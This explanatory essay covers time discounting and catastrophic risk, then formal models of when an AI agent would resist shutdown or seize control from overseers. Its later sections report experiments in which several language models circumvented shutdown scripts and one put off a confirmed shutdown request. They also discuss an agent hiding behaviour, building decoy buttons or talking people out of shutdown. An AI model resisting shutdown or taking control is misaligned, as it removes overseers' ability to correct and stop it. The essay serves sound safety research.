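A more patient planner always insists on a later extinction date. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner also accepts a higher immediate risk, but their figures consistently bear this out only when θ is 1 or less. At θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling. A patient planner gives most weight to distant centuries, when even slow growth will have brought utility close to that ceiling, so faster growth adds little. (Their text gives the tolerated risk at 3% as 0.0028%, but the probability they calculated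 is 0.0028, or 0.28%.)

Risk aversion (θ) matters far more here than the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable immediate risk from 45% to 0.28%. However, in a discounted sum θ also determines how much the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time, and Growiec and Prettner warn that this dislike may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

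The very low figures also depend on how far today's consumption is above the level at which utility is zero. The results for θ = 1 imply that it is about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, people today would then have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so no amount of growth could justify an immediate extinction risk above 0.5%. If today's consumption were only 50 times the zero-utility level, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 9% instead of 0.28%, which is not negligible but still far below 45%.

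With θ = 0.7 and growth of 30% a year, utility rises so fast that, at a discount rate of 1%, the AI-run economy has infinite value if it survives. The planner therefore accepts any immediate risk of catastrophe short of certainty. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the human-run economy also has infinite value, so the discounted sums cannot rank the two economies.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive. In its simplest model, they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 if its launch succeeds. If every year counts equally, an immediate launch benefits them in expectation as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers this threshold to about 44%, because most of the extra years are far away.

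Bostrom also lets the risk fall as safety research progresses, and asks how long to wait before launching. A 3% discount rate favours a later launch, since the danger comes early and most of the benefit comes late. But if life would be much better after a successful launch, discounting can favour an earlier one, because waiting postpones the better life.

### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

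The risk of extinction also affects the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, leave out pure time preference and assume that each year humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct and each person has a constant chance m of dying from other causes. A selfish person therefore weights next year by (1 − M)(1 − m).

Someone who cares about all their descendants equally multiplies the selfish person's discount factor by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If the population is constant, births make up for individual deaths and the discount factor becomes 1 − M. With M at 0.1% and m at 1.25%, the selfish person discounts by about 1.35% a year, while someone in a constant population who cares about all their descendants equally discounts by 0.1%. Someone who cares only about passing on their genes falls in between, because a child carries about half of a parent's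 genes.

Births can't make up for extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and will then have less reason to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk.

This exception matters a great deal, because people who pay for prevention usually expect it to work. A high extinction risk weakens the case for prevention only if much of the risk would remain afterwards. Suppose a society values every year of survival equally. If it faces a 10% risk every year, it can expect to survive about ten more years, and removing this year's risk adds only about one. But if the 10% risk lasts only this year and then falls to 0.1% a year, removing it adds about 100 years.

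### Losses that persist

Discounting weights losses by when they happen, but it can also matter whether they happen together. Stanca compares a gamble in which a single coin flip settles consumption in every future period with one in which a separate flip settles each period's consumption. Correlation aversion is a preference for the second gamble.

An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum is indifferent between the two gambles, because the sum depends only on each period's expected utility, and in both gambles each period has an even chance of being good or bad. Making the agent more risk-averse about each period's outcome doesn't change this.

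The neutral and cautious delivery robots from earlier show the difference. Both have β = 0.9, but the cautious robot takes the square root of the value of the future before averaging. Suppose a robot will deliver either 100 parcels or none on each of the next two days.

| How chance settles the two days | Neutral robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| One flip for both days | 95 | 47.5 |
| A fresh flip each day | 95 | 62.5 |
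| Two separate flips, both on the first day | 95 | 69.2 |

The last row separates two effects of using one flip for both days. When the robot learns everything on the first day, having one flip instead of two lowers the value from 69.2 to 47.5, because a good day can no longer make up for a bad one. But a single flip also reveals the second day's result on the first day, and the cautious robot prefers to learn results early. With two separate flips, learning both results early raises the value by 6.7. This gain is smaller than the loss from persistence, so the robot prefers a fresh flip each day.

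Stanca proves that, among smooth Kreps–Porteus preferences that favour early information at every discount factor, an agent is correlation-averse exactly when it is risk-averse and its relative risk aversion never falls as utility rises. This condition limits how much the agent can value early information. Only an agent that maximises an expected discounted sum is indifferent to correlation.

The persistence premium is the share of consumption an agent would give up to remove all persistence from its risks. The cautious robot's premium is 24%, because cutting every delivery by 24% lowers 62.5 to 47.5.

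Permanent disasters are an extreme case of persistence. Suppose a robot will deliver 100 parcels a day forever unless its van is destroyed tonight, which has a 10% chance of happening and would be permanent. Now suppose instead that the van has an independent 10% chance of breaking down each day and is always repaired overnight. In both cases, the robot delivers an average of 90 parcels on every future day. The neutral robot values both futures at 900. The cautious robot values the first at 810 and the second at about 897, so it would give up almost 10% of its deliveries to make the damage repairable.

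The neutral robot counts every day that a permanent loss destroys, but it adds no extra penalty when all the bad days fall in the same possible future. A designer who considers an unrecoverable disaster worse than scattered losses with the same daily average needs an objective that is not a sum over periods.

The size of the extra penalty is harder to determine. In the model of stock prices that Epstein and colleagues examined, Stanca calculates a persistence premium of 30% at a risk aversion of 7.5, and 40% at 10. These premiums seem too high, since the persistent part of consumption growth in the model is small. A 2024 experiment by Kirsten Rohde and Xiaoyu Yu measured correlation aversion directly, and Stanca finds that a risk aversion of only about 1 to 1.2 would explain the correlation aversion they measured. Stanca proposes adding a parameter so that increasing correlation aversion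 has less effect on the taste for early information.

Correlation aversion can have a large effect on policy. In a model of income tax, Stanca varies how strongly children inherit their parents' ability, and so how much inequality persists between generations. With a discounted sum, raising this persistence from 0 to 0.6 moves the best rate of tax progressivity from 33% to 35%. With Epstein–Zin preferences and a risk aversion of 10, it moves the best rate from 45% to 52%. Higher risk aversion alone could explain why the best rate starts at 45% rather than 33%, but correlation aversion would predict the stronger response to persistence.

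### Agents that differ only when disaster is possible

An agent is also correlation-averse if it maximises the expected value of a concave function of its total utility over a trajectory. Some concave functions turn the total into a product with one factor per period, and economists call the resulting preferences multiplicative. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) compares these preferences with discounted utility in a model of economic growth and pollution. The planner with multiplicative preferences has no pure time preference but is averse to risks to total utility.

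Such a planner can still seem impatient if the world might end at any time. Extra consumption now increases the total in every future, including short ones, where the total is low and an extra unit matters most. Extra consumption later helps only in futures that last until then, which have larger totals.

As a result, both kinds of preference can explain the same economy at the same interest rate, as long as pollution does no harm. But when pollution raises the risk of a permanent collapse, a planner with multiplicative preferences wants much stricter limits on it. In a climate example in the working paper *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2013), switching to multiplicative preferences affects policy about as much as multiplying the risk of collapse by 100. That factor measures the combined effect of removing pure time preference and adding an aversion to risks to total utility. Still,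 the example shows that a model of an agent could fit its ordinary choices perfectly and be badly wrong about how it would treat a catastrophe.

Climate models with Epstein–Zin preferences support the same conclusion. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) reports that choosing such preferences to fit evidence on risk aversion and intertemporal substitution significantly raises the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. It also reports that the threat of an irreversible tipping point raises this cost immediately, even under moderate assumptions about its likelihood and harm. Stanca notes that persistent productivity shocks add substantially to the cost in the version Yongyang Cai and Thomas Lontzek published in 2019. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of correlation aversion, since the cost also depends on risk aversion and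 the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

*Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger 2012) argues that a consistent attitude to risk rules out pure time preference. It proves this for agents that have a finite horizon and dislike risk for its own sake, not just because it makes consumption uneven. The proof assumes that such an agent ranks gambles the same way today and later, and that it places no value on information it cannot use.

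The conflict arises, for example, if the delivery robot from earlier has multiplier preferences. With θ = 50 and β = 0.9, it would give up about 1.4 parcels for early news it can't use, but with β = 1 it would give up none. For it to give up none with β = 0.9, its aversion to risk would have to change with the date.

Traeger's agent still gives less weight to the future when the future is uncertain. With θ = 50, it values an even chance of gaining 0 or 100 parcels the same as a certain gain of 28, although the average gain is 50. But it considers an even chance of losing 0 or 100 parcels as bad as a certain loss of 72. This caution shrinks uncertain benefits and magnifies uncertain harms, whereas pure time preference shrinks both distant benefits and distant harms.

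Not everyone will accept Traeger's conditions. Kubler and colleagues point out that standard models cannot combine time consistency, separate attitudes to risk and time, and indifference to when a risk resolves. Traeger combines them by giving up pure time preference, but someone who objects more to weighing all periods equally than to giving something up for useless information could reasonably choose differently. Removing the discount also brings back the problem of infinite totals when the horizon is infinite.

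### Disasters with an uncertain date

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 will receive a prize worth 1. If the prize comes at step 2, its discounted value is 0.25. If it comes at step 1 or step 3 with equal chances, its expected discounted value is (0.5 + 0.125)/2, or 0.3125. The average delay is the same, but the agent prefers the gamble because the prize gains more value by coming a step earlier than it loses by coming a step later. Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a time lottery. The agent's attitude to risk in the size of prizes makes no difference here, because the size is fixed.

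For a harm, the agent has the opposite preference and would rather suffer it at step 2 for certain. Uncertainty about timing can greatly change how much weight the agent gives a catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a disaster exactly 100 years away keeps about 5% of its weight. If the disaster instead has a 1% chance of happening each year until it does, the average wait is still 100 years, but its expected weight is 25%. So we can't work out how much a discounting agent should spend on prevention from the average date alone.

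Most people don't seem to share this taste for uncertain dates. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real incentives in which almost all subjects violated the prediction that they would prefer time lotteries to sure dates.

We can model these people by applying a concave function to the discounted value of the prize before averaging. A square root isn't concave enough, because the agent would still prefer the gamble above (0.53) to the sure date (0.5). A logarithm makes the agent indifferent between them. With −1/x, the gamble is worth −5 and the sure date −4, so the agent prefers the sure date.

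But that agent has another odd preference. Suppose a coin flip decides whether it gets a prize of 10 or a prize of 1, and before the flip it must choose which prize would come now and which would come one step later. Most people would want the larger prize to come now, a preference that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. With −1/x, the average value is −1.05 if the larger prize would come now and −0.6 if the smaller one would, so the agent prefers to delay the larger prize.

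DeJarnette and colleagues prove that this happens across a very broad class of models, including many that drop expected utility or constant discounting. In these models, an agent that prefers a sure date to a time lottery in even one case violates stochastic impatience. A designer can accept that violation and use a model like the one above, or keep the independence axiom for gambles within a period but relax it for gambles across periods. Stanca reports that Epstein–Zin and multiplier preferences satisfy stochastic impatience unless risk aversion is too high relative to the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. An agent can therefore be both correlation-averse and stochastically impatient.

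### Disasters that dominate the calculation

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that expected utility can break down when extreme outcomes are not rare enough. Suppose consumption has a one-half chance of falling to half its present level, a one-quarter chance of falling to a quarter, a one-eighth chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. If utility is −1/consumption, each of these infinitely many possibilities contributes −1 to expected utility, so the total is minus infinity. Discounting doesn't help, since any positive fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

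Weitzman's own argument was about climate change. Scientists must estimate how uncertain the climate is from limited data, so their forecasts should have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. The Globalist's *Climate Change* concludes from this that policy should focus on avoiding the possibility of catastrophic damage.

William Nordhaus and other economists replied that the result needs both a fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the example, logarithmic utility gives a finite loss, equivalent to a sure 75% fall in consumption. Setting a floor under utility also makes the expected loss finite. If utility is −1/consumption, lowering the floor from −1,000 to −1,000,000 reduces expected utility from about −11 to about −21. The floor matters much more with higher risk aversion.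 If utility is −1/(2 × consumption²), the same change makes the expected loss about 32 times as large.

Weitzman's problem therefore comes from risk aversion and the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and changing the discount rate can't solve it. The replies remove the infinity, but someone still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* points out that the argument also doesn't determine how much tail risks should raise the value of cutting emissions.

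The mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky has the opposite worry, that standard objectives can ignore disasters altogether. If rewards are bounded, then whenever a discounted sum prefers one stream to another, there is some date after which nothing that happens could reverse the preference. Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the present. Similarly, under expected utility with bounded utility, a disaster with a small enough probability cannot change a strict preference. Chichilnisky proposes adding a second term to the objective that responds only to the very distant future or to the rarest events.

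The usual reply about rare events is that expected utility already weights a disaster in proportion to its size. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The disaster stops mattering only when its probability keeps shrinking while the loss stays the same, and people seem to accept this when they drive across town to save a few dollars at a slight risk to their lives.

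The objection about time is harder to dismiss, but the remedy of adding long-run average reward to the discounted sum can leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose the discounted sum uses γ = 0.9 and the long-run average is multiplied by 100. Reinforcing a dam costs 5 units once and then yields an extra 0.1 units a year forever. The work adds 10 to the long-run term whenever the agent does it, but it lowers the discounted sum by 4.1 if done now and by only 1.4 if done in ten years. Waiting longer is always better, but never doing the work is worst. An agent that reconsiders every year will therefore keep putting off the work.

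## What formal models say about patience, power-seeking and shutdown

An agent that is switched off loses any reward it would have earned later. A patient agent gives that lost reward more weight than an impatient one does, so it has more reason to resist shutdown.

### The price of staying on

Suppose an agent earns r per step. It can accept shutdown after the current step, or pay c now and keep running forever. If it pays, it gets a value of γr from the next step, γ²r from the step after that, and so on, which adds up to γr/(1−γ). So it pays when

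c < γr/(1−γ)

Rearranging gives a threshold for the discount factor:

γ* = c/(c + r)

An agent gives up reward to stay on if its discount factor γ is above the threshold γ*, and otherwise accepts shutdown. If resisting means giving up nine steps' worth of reward, the threshold is 0.9. The agent resists only because it can't earn r while it is off, so it needs no survival instinct. If its reward for running were −r per step, it would give up reward to be shut down.

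The result changes if the reward grows. The table shows the most reward the agent would give up, in multiples of its current reward per step.

| Discount factor | Constant reward | Reward grows 5% per step | Reward grows 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 99 | no limit | no limit |

An agent with γ = 0.9 whose reward grows by 10% per step resists shutdown as strongly as one with γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Impatience limits how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown only if discounting shrinks future rewards faster than they grow. No reward grows forever, but even temporary growth can greatly increase this amount. If a reward grows by 5% per step and stops growing after 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still give up about 6,000 times its current reward to avoid shutdown.

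Impatience also gives little protection when a large reward is close. With γ = 0.5, an agent that expects 1,000 units of reward at the next step would give up as much as 500 units now to delay shutdown by one step.

### When shutdown is only a risk

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, replaces certain shutdown with a probability p of shutdown at each step. The agent can end the risk by taking control from its human overseers. This costs C, plus the reward for that step, and it always works. Taking control is worthwhile when

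C < γr/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p))

The first term on the right is the value of running safely from the next step on, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. If p = 1, this is the earlier condition with c = C + r.

For γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the agent would give up as much as about 49 steps' worth of reward to take control. For γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up as much as 3.7. An agent with γ = 0.5 would not take control even if the risk were 50% and C were zero, because it would lose more reward by missing a step than it would gain by being safe from shutdown.

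Saklakov's critical patience lemma states that for any positive risk of shutdown p and any finite cost C, the agent takes control if its discount factor is above some threshold below 1. When C is zero, the threshold is 1/(1 + √p). It is 0.5 if shutdown is certain, 0.91 if the risk is 1% per step, and 0.99 if the risk is one in 10,000. Lowering the risk of shutdown therefore makes an agent of given patience less inclined to resist, but a sufficiently patient agent resists even a tiny risk.

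The lemma depends heavily on the assumption that taking control always works. Suppose that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps of reward, and a successful takeover is worth 99. The agent then needs a better than 51% chance of success, even if the attempt itself uses up only one step of reward.

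### Why most goals favour keeping options open

These calculations assume that the agent earns reward only while it runs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the agent's goal as unknown. In its model, a goal assigns a reward to every state of a finite environment, including the one in which the agent is switched off. Some goals therefore favour shutdown, and the theorems concern how many do.

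They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from state s under a given goal, and the average is over goals. Subtracting R(s), the reward of the current state, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts this total to a per-step value, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

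For example, suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent's power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of their two rewards.

Power can also depend on patience. Suppose an agent has two possible states, and it can stay in the first but must return there after each step in the second. In the first state, a nearly myopic agent has power of about 2/3, because it can choose either state for its next step. A perfectly patient agent has power of 7/12, because it can spend at most half its time in the second state.

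Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most of the ways of reassigning a goal's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in a kitchen, in a garden or in the off state, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and the off state gets the highest reward in two of them. A perfectly patient agent therefore avoids shutdown in the other four. If it could settle in any of 999 places besides the off state, and all the rewards differed, it would avoid shutdown in 999 out of every 1,000 assignments.

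Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much power for most goals. Under some further conditions, choosing the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most goals. But the copy must match at every step. If the agent can enter the off state immediately and stay there, its other options must include a state it can also enter immediately and never leave. A thousand rooms at the end of a long corridor don't meet this requirement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy.

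The theorems about perfectly patient agents apply much more widely, because these agents maximise long-run average reward, which doesn't depend on the route they take. The theorems therefore compare only the patterns of behaviour that an agent can keep up forever. For most goals, such an agent will not settle permanently in any particular state if it has other places to settle. It may pass through other states on its way, but it can't leave the off state, so avoiding the off state as a final destination means never entering it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If moving left would run the player into a ghost, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states favour moving right.

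A simple example shows why patience matters. Suppose an agent can enter the off state now, or walk for 20 steps without reward and then settle in the best of nine other places. The off state and the nine places each give a random reward between 0 and 1 for every step the agent spends there.

| Discount factor | Share of goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 26% |
| 0.999 | 12% |
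| 1 | 10% |

The agent with γ = 0.9 usually chooses shutdown because the walk removes 88% of the value of anything at the other end.

Turner and colleagues prove their result about avoiding shutdown only for agents that maximise average reward. They show that power changes smoothly near γ = 1, but they do not connect the behaviour of the most patient agents with that of slightly less patient ones, which they leave to later work. Blackwell optimality provides much of this connection for any one goal, because policies that are optimal when γ is above a threshold also achieve the best long-run average reward, but the threshold depends on the environment.

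In these theorems, "most" means only that at least as many assignments of rewards favour an option as oppose it, so a result can hold for "most" goals when the split is even. This is much weaker than the claim Saklakov cites them for, that almost all reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

### Do the counts predict anything?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One is that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering anyone. An agent might keep its options open so that it can save whales, and an agent that values people's welfare wouldn't sacrifice that welfare for a little more flexibility. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but don't prove it.

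Thorstad also questions whether the number of available states is a good guide to behaviour. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, the reason is that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next. But then the number of states outside Dreamland isn't a reliable guide to behaviour either.

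This is a strong objection to reading the counts as probabilities, because they depend partly on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. It does not affect how much reward an agent will give up to stay on, which is up to γr/(1−γ) if the agent receives r per step while running and nothing while off.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on the goals it would have if its rewards were reassigned. Most ways of rearranging a kind person's values would make that person monstrous, but this doesn't mean the person is likely to become so. The number of reward assignments that lead to power-seeking matters only if training could easily have produced those other goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely in practice than others, and their model does not include training.

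*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests the idea in a more general setting. Earlier theorems assumed that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney lets agents have any utility function over final outcomes, and measures power by the range of gambles over those outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position's range extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

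But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster would prefer the first position, where it can rule the disaster out, while an agent that only wants one particular outcome would prefer the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% rather than about 11%.

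| Agent | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid one disaster | 100% | 92% |
| Wants one particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

No measure of power that ranks one position above the other predicts both agents' choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict agents' choices without further assumptions about their goals.

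The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent could gain nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Even then, the agent might not try if it already expects to do well or if trying has serious downsides. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the general usefulness of power is only weak evidence of what an agent will do.

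Time preference affects how much an agent would give up to gain power, even when it prefers more power to less. If taking control of a power station affects only what happens after step 1,000, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 prefers to have that control but would give up almost nothing for it.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals, so in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only training-compatible goals, those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training.

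Since the agent has never visited any of these states, changing their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data. Suppose shutdown is the best action under some goal. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to such a state would be more than one, shutdown must have a higher reward than that state, because otherwise going there would be better. Swapping the two rewards then makes it optimal to stay on, and the new goal fits the training data equally well.

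If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A higher discount factor raises this share because more distant states then qualify.

For example, suppose the agent faces a corridor of 1,000 spots, one step apart, and can stop at any of them for good.

| Discount factor | Spots that pass the test | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
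|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 99.8% |

These shares depend on the agent receiving a reward for shutdown only once. If it instead received a reward for every step it spent switched off, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, the swap would not always work for spots further down the corridor unless γ were 1.

Krakovna and Kramar make other simplifying assumptions, including that rewards are never negative. Without this one, an agent could receive negative rewards while running and zero once off, and would then want to shut down as soon as possible.

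Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects most strongly to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. This assumption implies that an agent learns nothing from training about situations it hasn't seen. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake. Real networks learn features that many situations share, such as what theft is. Thorstad argues that an agent could similarly learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

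This objection to the percentages is convincing, but shared features can also lead an agent to the wrong goal. The game-playing agent described earlier, for example, headed for the end of the level even after researchers moved the coin. Generalising from training makes some goals far more likely than others, but it doesn't guarantee that the likely ones favour accepting shutdown.

### Thornley's Third Theorem

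*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) starts from what must be true of a useful agent's preferences, rather than from random goals, and derives what the agent would sacrifice to control its shutdown button. An earlier theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to stop people from pressing the button when it can do so without sacrificing anything. The Third Theorem covers cases where interfering requires a sacrifice.

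Thornley measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, called its utility at that step. The theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do, and adds three conditions:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto indifference: if two trajectories have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown, the agent finds them equally good.
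- Patience: in the situation in question, the agent would give up some utility at an earlier step for a large enough gain later, and would turn down an earlier gain that came with a large enough loss later.

An agent is minimally patient if it meets the last condition in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't require the agent's objective to be a sum of utilities, so it also covers objectives such as the worst-day rule.

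Suppose an agent looks for facts and expects to find 10 today and 10 tomorrow. It would give up one fact today for two more tomorrow, so it prefers finding 9 and then 12 to its current plan. It would refuse one more fact today if that meant finding two fewer tomorrow, so it prefers its current plan to finding 11 and then 8. Another option is to find 10 facts today and then shut down. By completeness, the agent either prefers its current plan to this option, prefers this option, or is indifferent between the two.

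| How the agent ranks the current plan against shutdown | What follows by transitivity |
|---|---|
| Prefers the current plan | It prefers 9 facts and then 12 to 10 facts and then shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to prevent shutdown |
| Prefers shutdown | It prefers 10 facts and then shutdown to 11 facts and then 8, so it would give up a fact today to cause shutdown |
| Finds them equally good | It would give up a fact today to prevent shutdown and then find 12, or to cause shutdown and avoid finding only 8 |

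The proof shows only that a minimally patient agent with complete and transitive preferences will sometimes make a sacrifice to affect whether it shuts down. It does not determine which case applies. Thornley infers that such an agent will often spend time, energy or computing power on this, which also requires that it can influence the shutdown button.

Thornley gives a more striking example. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step. Suppose it would shut down after the second step in either case, and doesn't care whether it shuts down right after the first step or after a second step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing now and stay on to find 101 facts than find 50 now and shut down immediately afterward.

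This takes very little patience. If the agent maximises a discounted sum, it makes the trade whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts now to find 101 at the next step.

Thornley concludes that any impatience makes an agent less useful, but that an agent needs some patience to be useful at all, and that patience could make it harder to shut down. An agent without even minimal patience considers only the next step, and to people it would appear to be "flailing wildly". A discounted training reward might still help if designers could ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent would make.

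The severity of this trade-off depends on the task. Suppose an agent writes a report in 50 steps and would have to give up 10,000 steps' worth of reward to disable its off switch. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, it values the end of the report at about 60% of its full worth, and would give up at most 99 steps' worth of reward to stay on. The trade-off is much more severe for an agent that runs a factory for ten years, because useful work and resistance to shutdown require similar patience. The theorem doesn't show which situation is more common.

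Researchers have proposed designs that could avoid this conclusion, either by giving up completeness or by limiting how far ahead the agent looks. Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident this dislike was strong and general enough. An agent might learn not to block the button but still hide its behaviour, build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The more patient the agent is, the more effort it would put into looking for methods that training had missed.

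### What a request to shut down changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that Thornley's models leave out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something from the pavement but drop it when told to, so its preference when nobody objects doesn't show what it will do after a command. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep working may prefer to stop once someone asks.

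An operator's urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing would cause serious harm. An agent that cares about that harm may want to shut down even if it has no special respect for orders. Thorstad accepts that training may not produce agents that always do what people want, but argues that this falls far short of showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Both points show that the theorems don't establish how a well-trained agent would respond to a reasonable request. Neither point contradicts the Third Theorem, because the utilities it covers can include a penalty for disobedience. If that penalty is large enough, the agent would rarely prefer to resist. So the disagreement is about whether training reliably produces such a penalty, which a theorem about preferences can't settle.

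A patient agent has more to lose from shutdown, but if its goals include other people's welfare, it also has more reason to stop when someone warns it of a distant disaster. An agent that discounts the future heavily has little reason to heed such a warning, even if it cares about the people who would suffer.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Most of these models assume an agent that acts optimally for a definite goal and has a known discount factor, γ. A trained network may have no such goal, and the γ used to train it may not describe its preferences. The models therefore can't show how often trained systems will resist shutdown. They can still show that an agent can resist without any wish to survive, and that its resistance depends on its patience, the reward still to come and how much it would lose by interfering.

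*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) relaxes the assumption that agents are perfect and examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. Suppose that every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. The paper proves that, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

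Gunter and colleagues mention heavy discounting as one reason an objective might favour shutdown. In that case, their result would help only if the agent were clearly on the safe side of the threshold. Suppose resisting requires giving up 100 steps' worth of reward and the agent would give up at most 99. Resisting is then nearly optimal, so the condition on all nearly optimal policies fails unless the margin for counting as nearly optimal is very small. The result also doesn't apply if training gave the agent a different goal from the one its designers analysed.

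A separate proof covers language models and doesn't require a reward function. If a model usually shuts down in tests, and its inputs in use differ only slightly from the test inputs, the probability that it shuts down can fall only by a limited amount. The proof gives no assurance about a model that already resists shutdown in tests.

Language models sometimes resist shutdown, but they don't behave much like an agent protecting a long stream of future reward. Thorstad describes experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated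 the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. This suggests that the resistance came from confusion about which instruction took priority, at least in those models.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) examines the reasons that seven models gave for not stopping during software tasks. Some models doubted that the request was genuine, especially when it cited an emergency in a live system. When a shutdown was scheduled, they more often put the task first. Moonshot's model Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still put it off because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

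A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. But if it was in this case, the behaviour required very little patience. The remaining work was one step away, so even an agent with γ = 0.5 would have given finishing it half its undiscounted value.

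## Proposals and experiments that limit an agent's concern for the future

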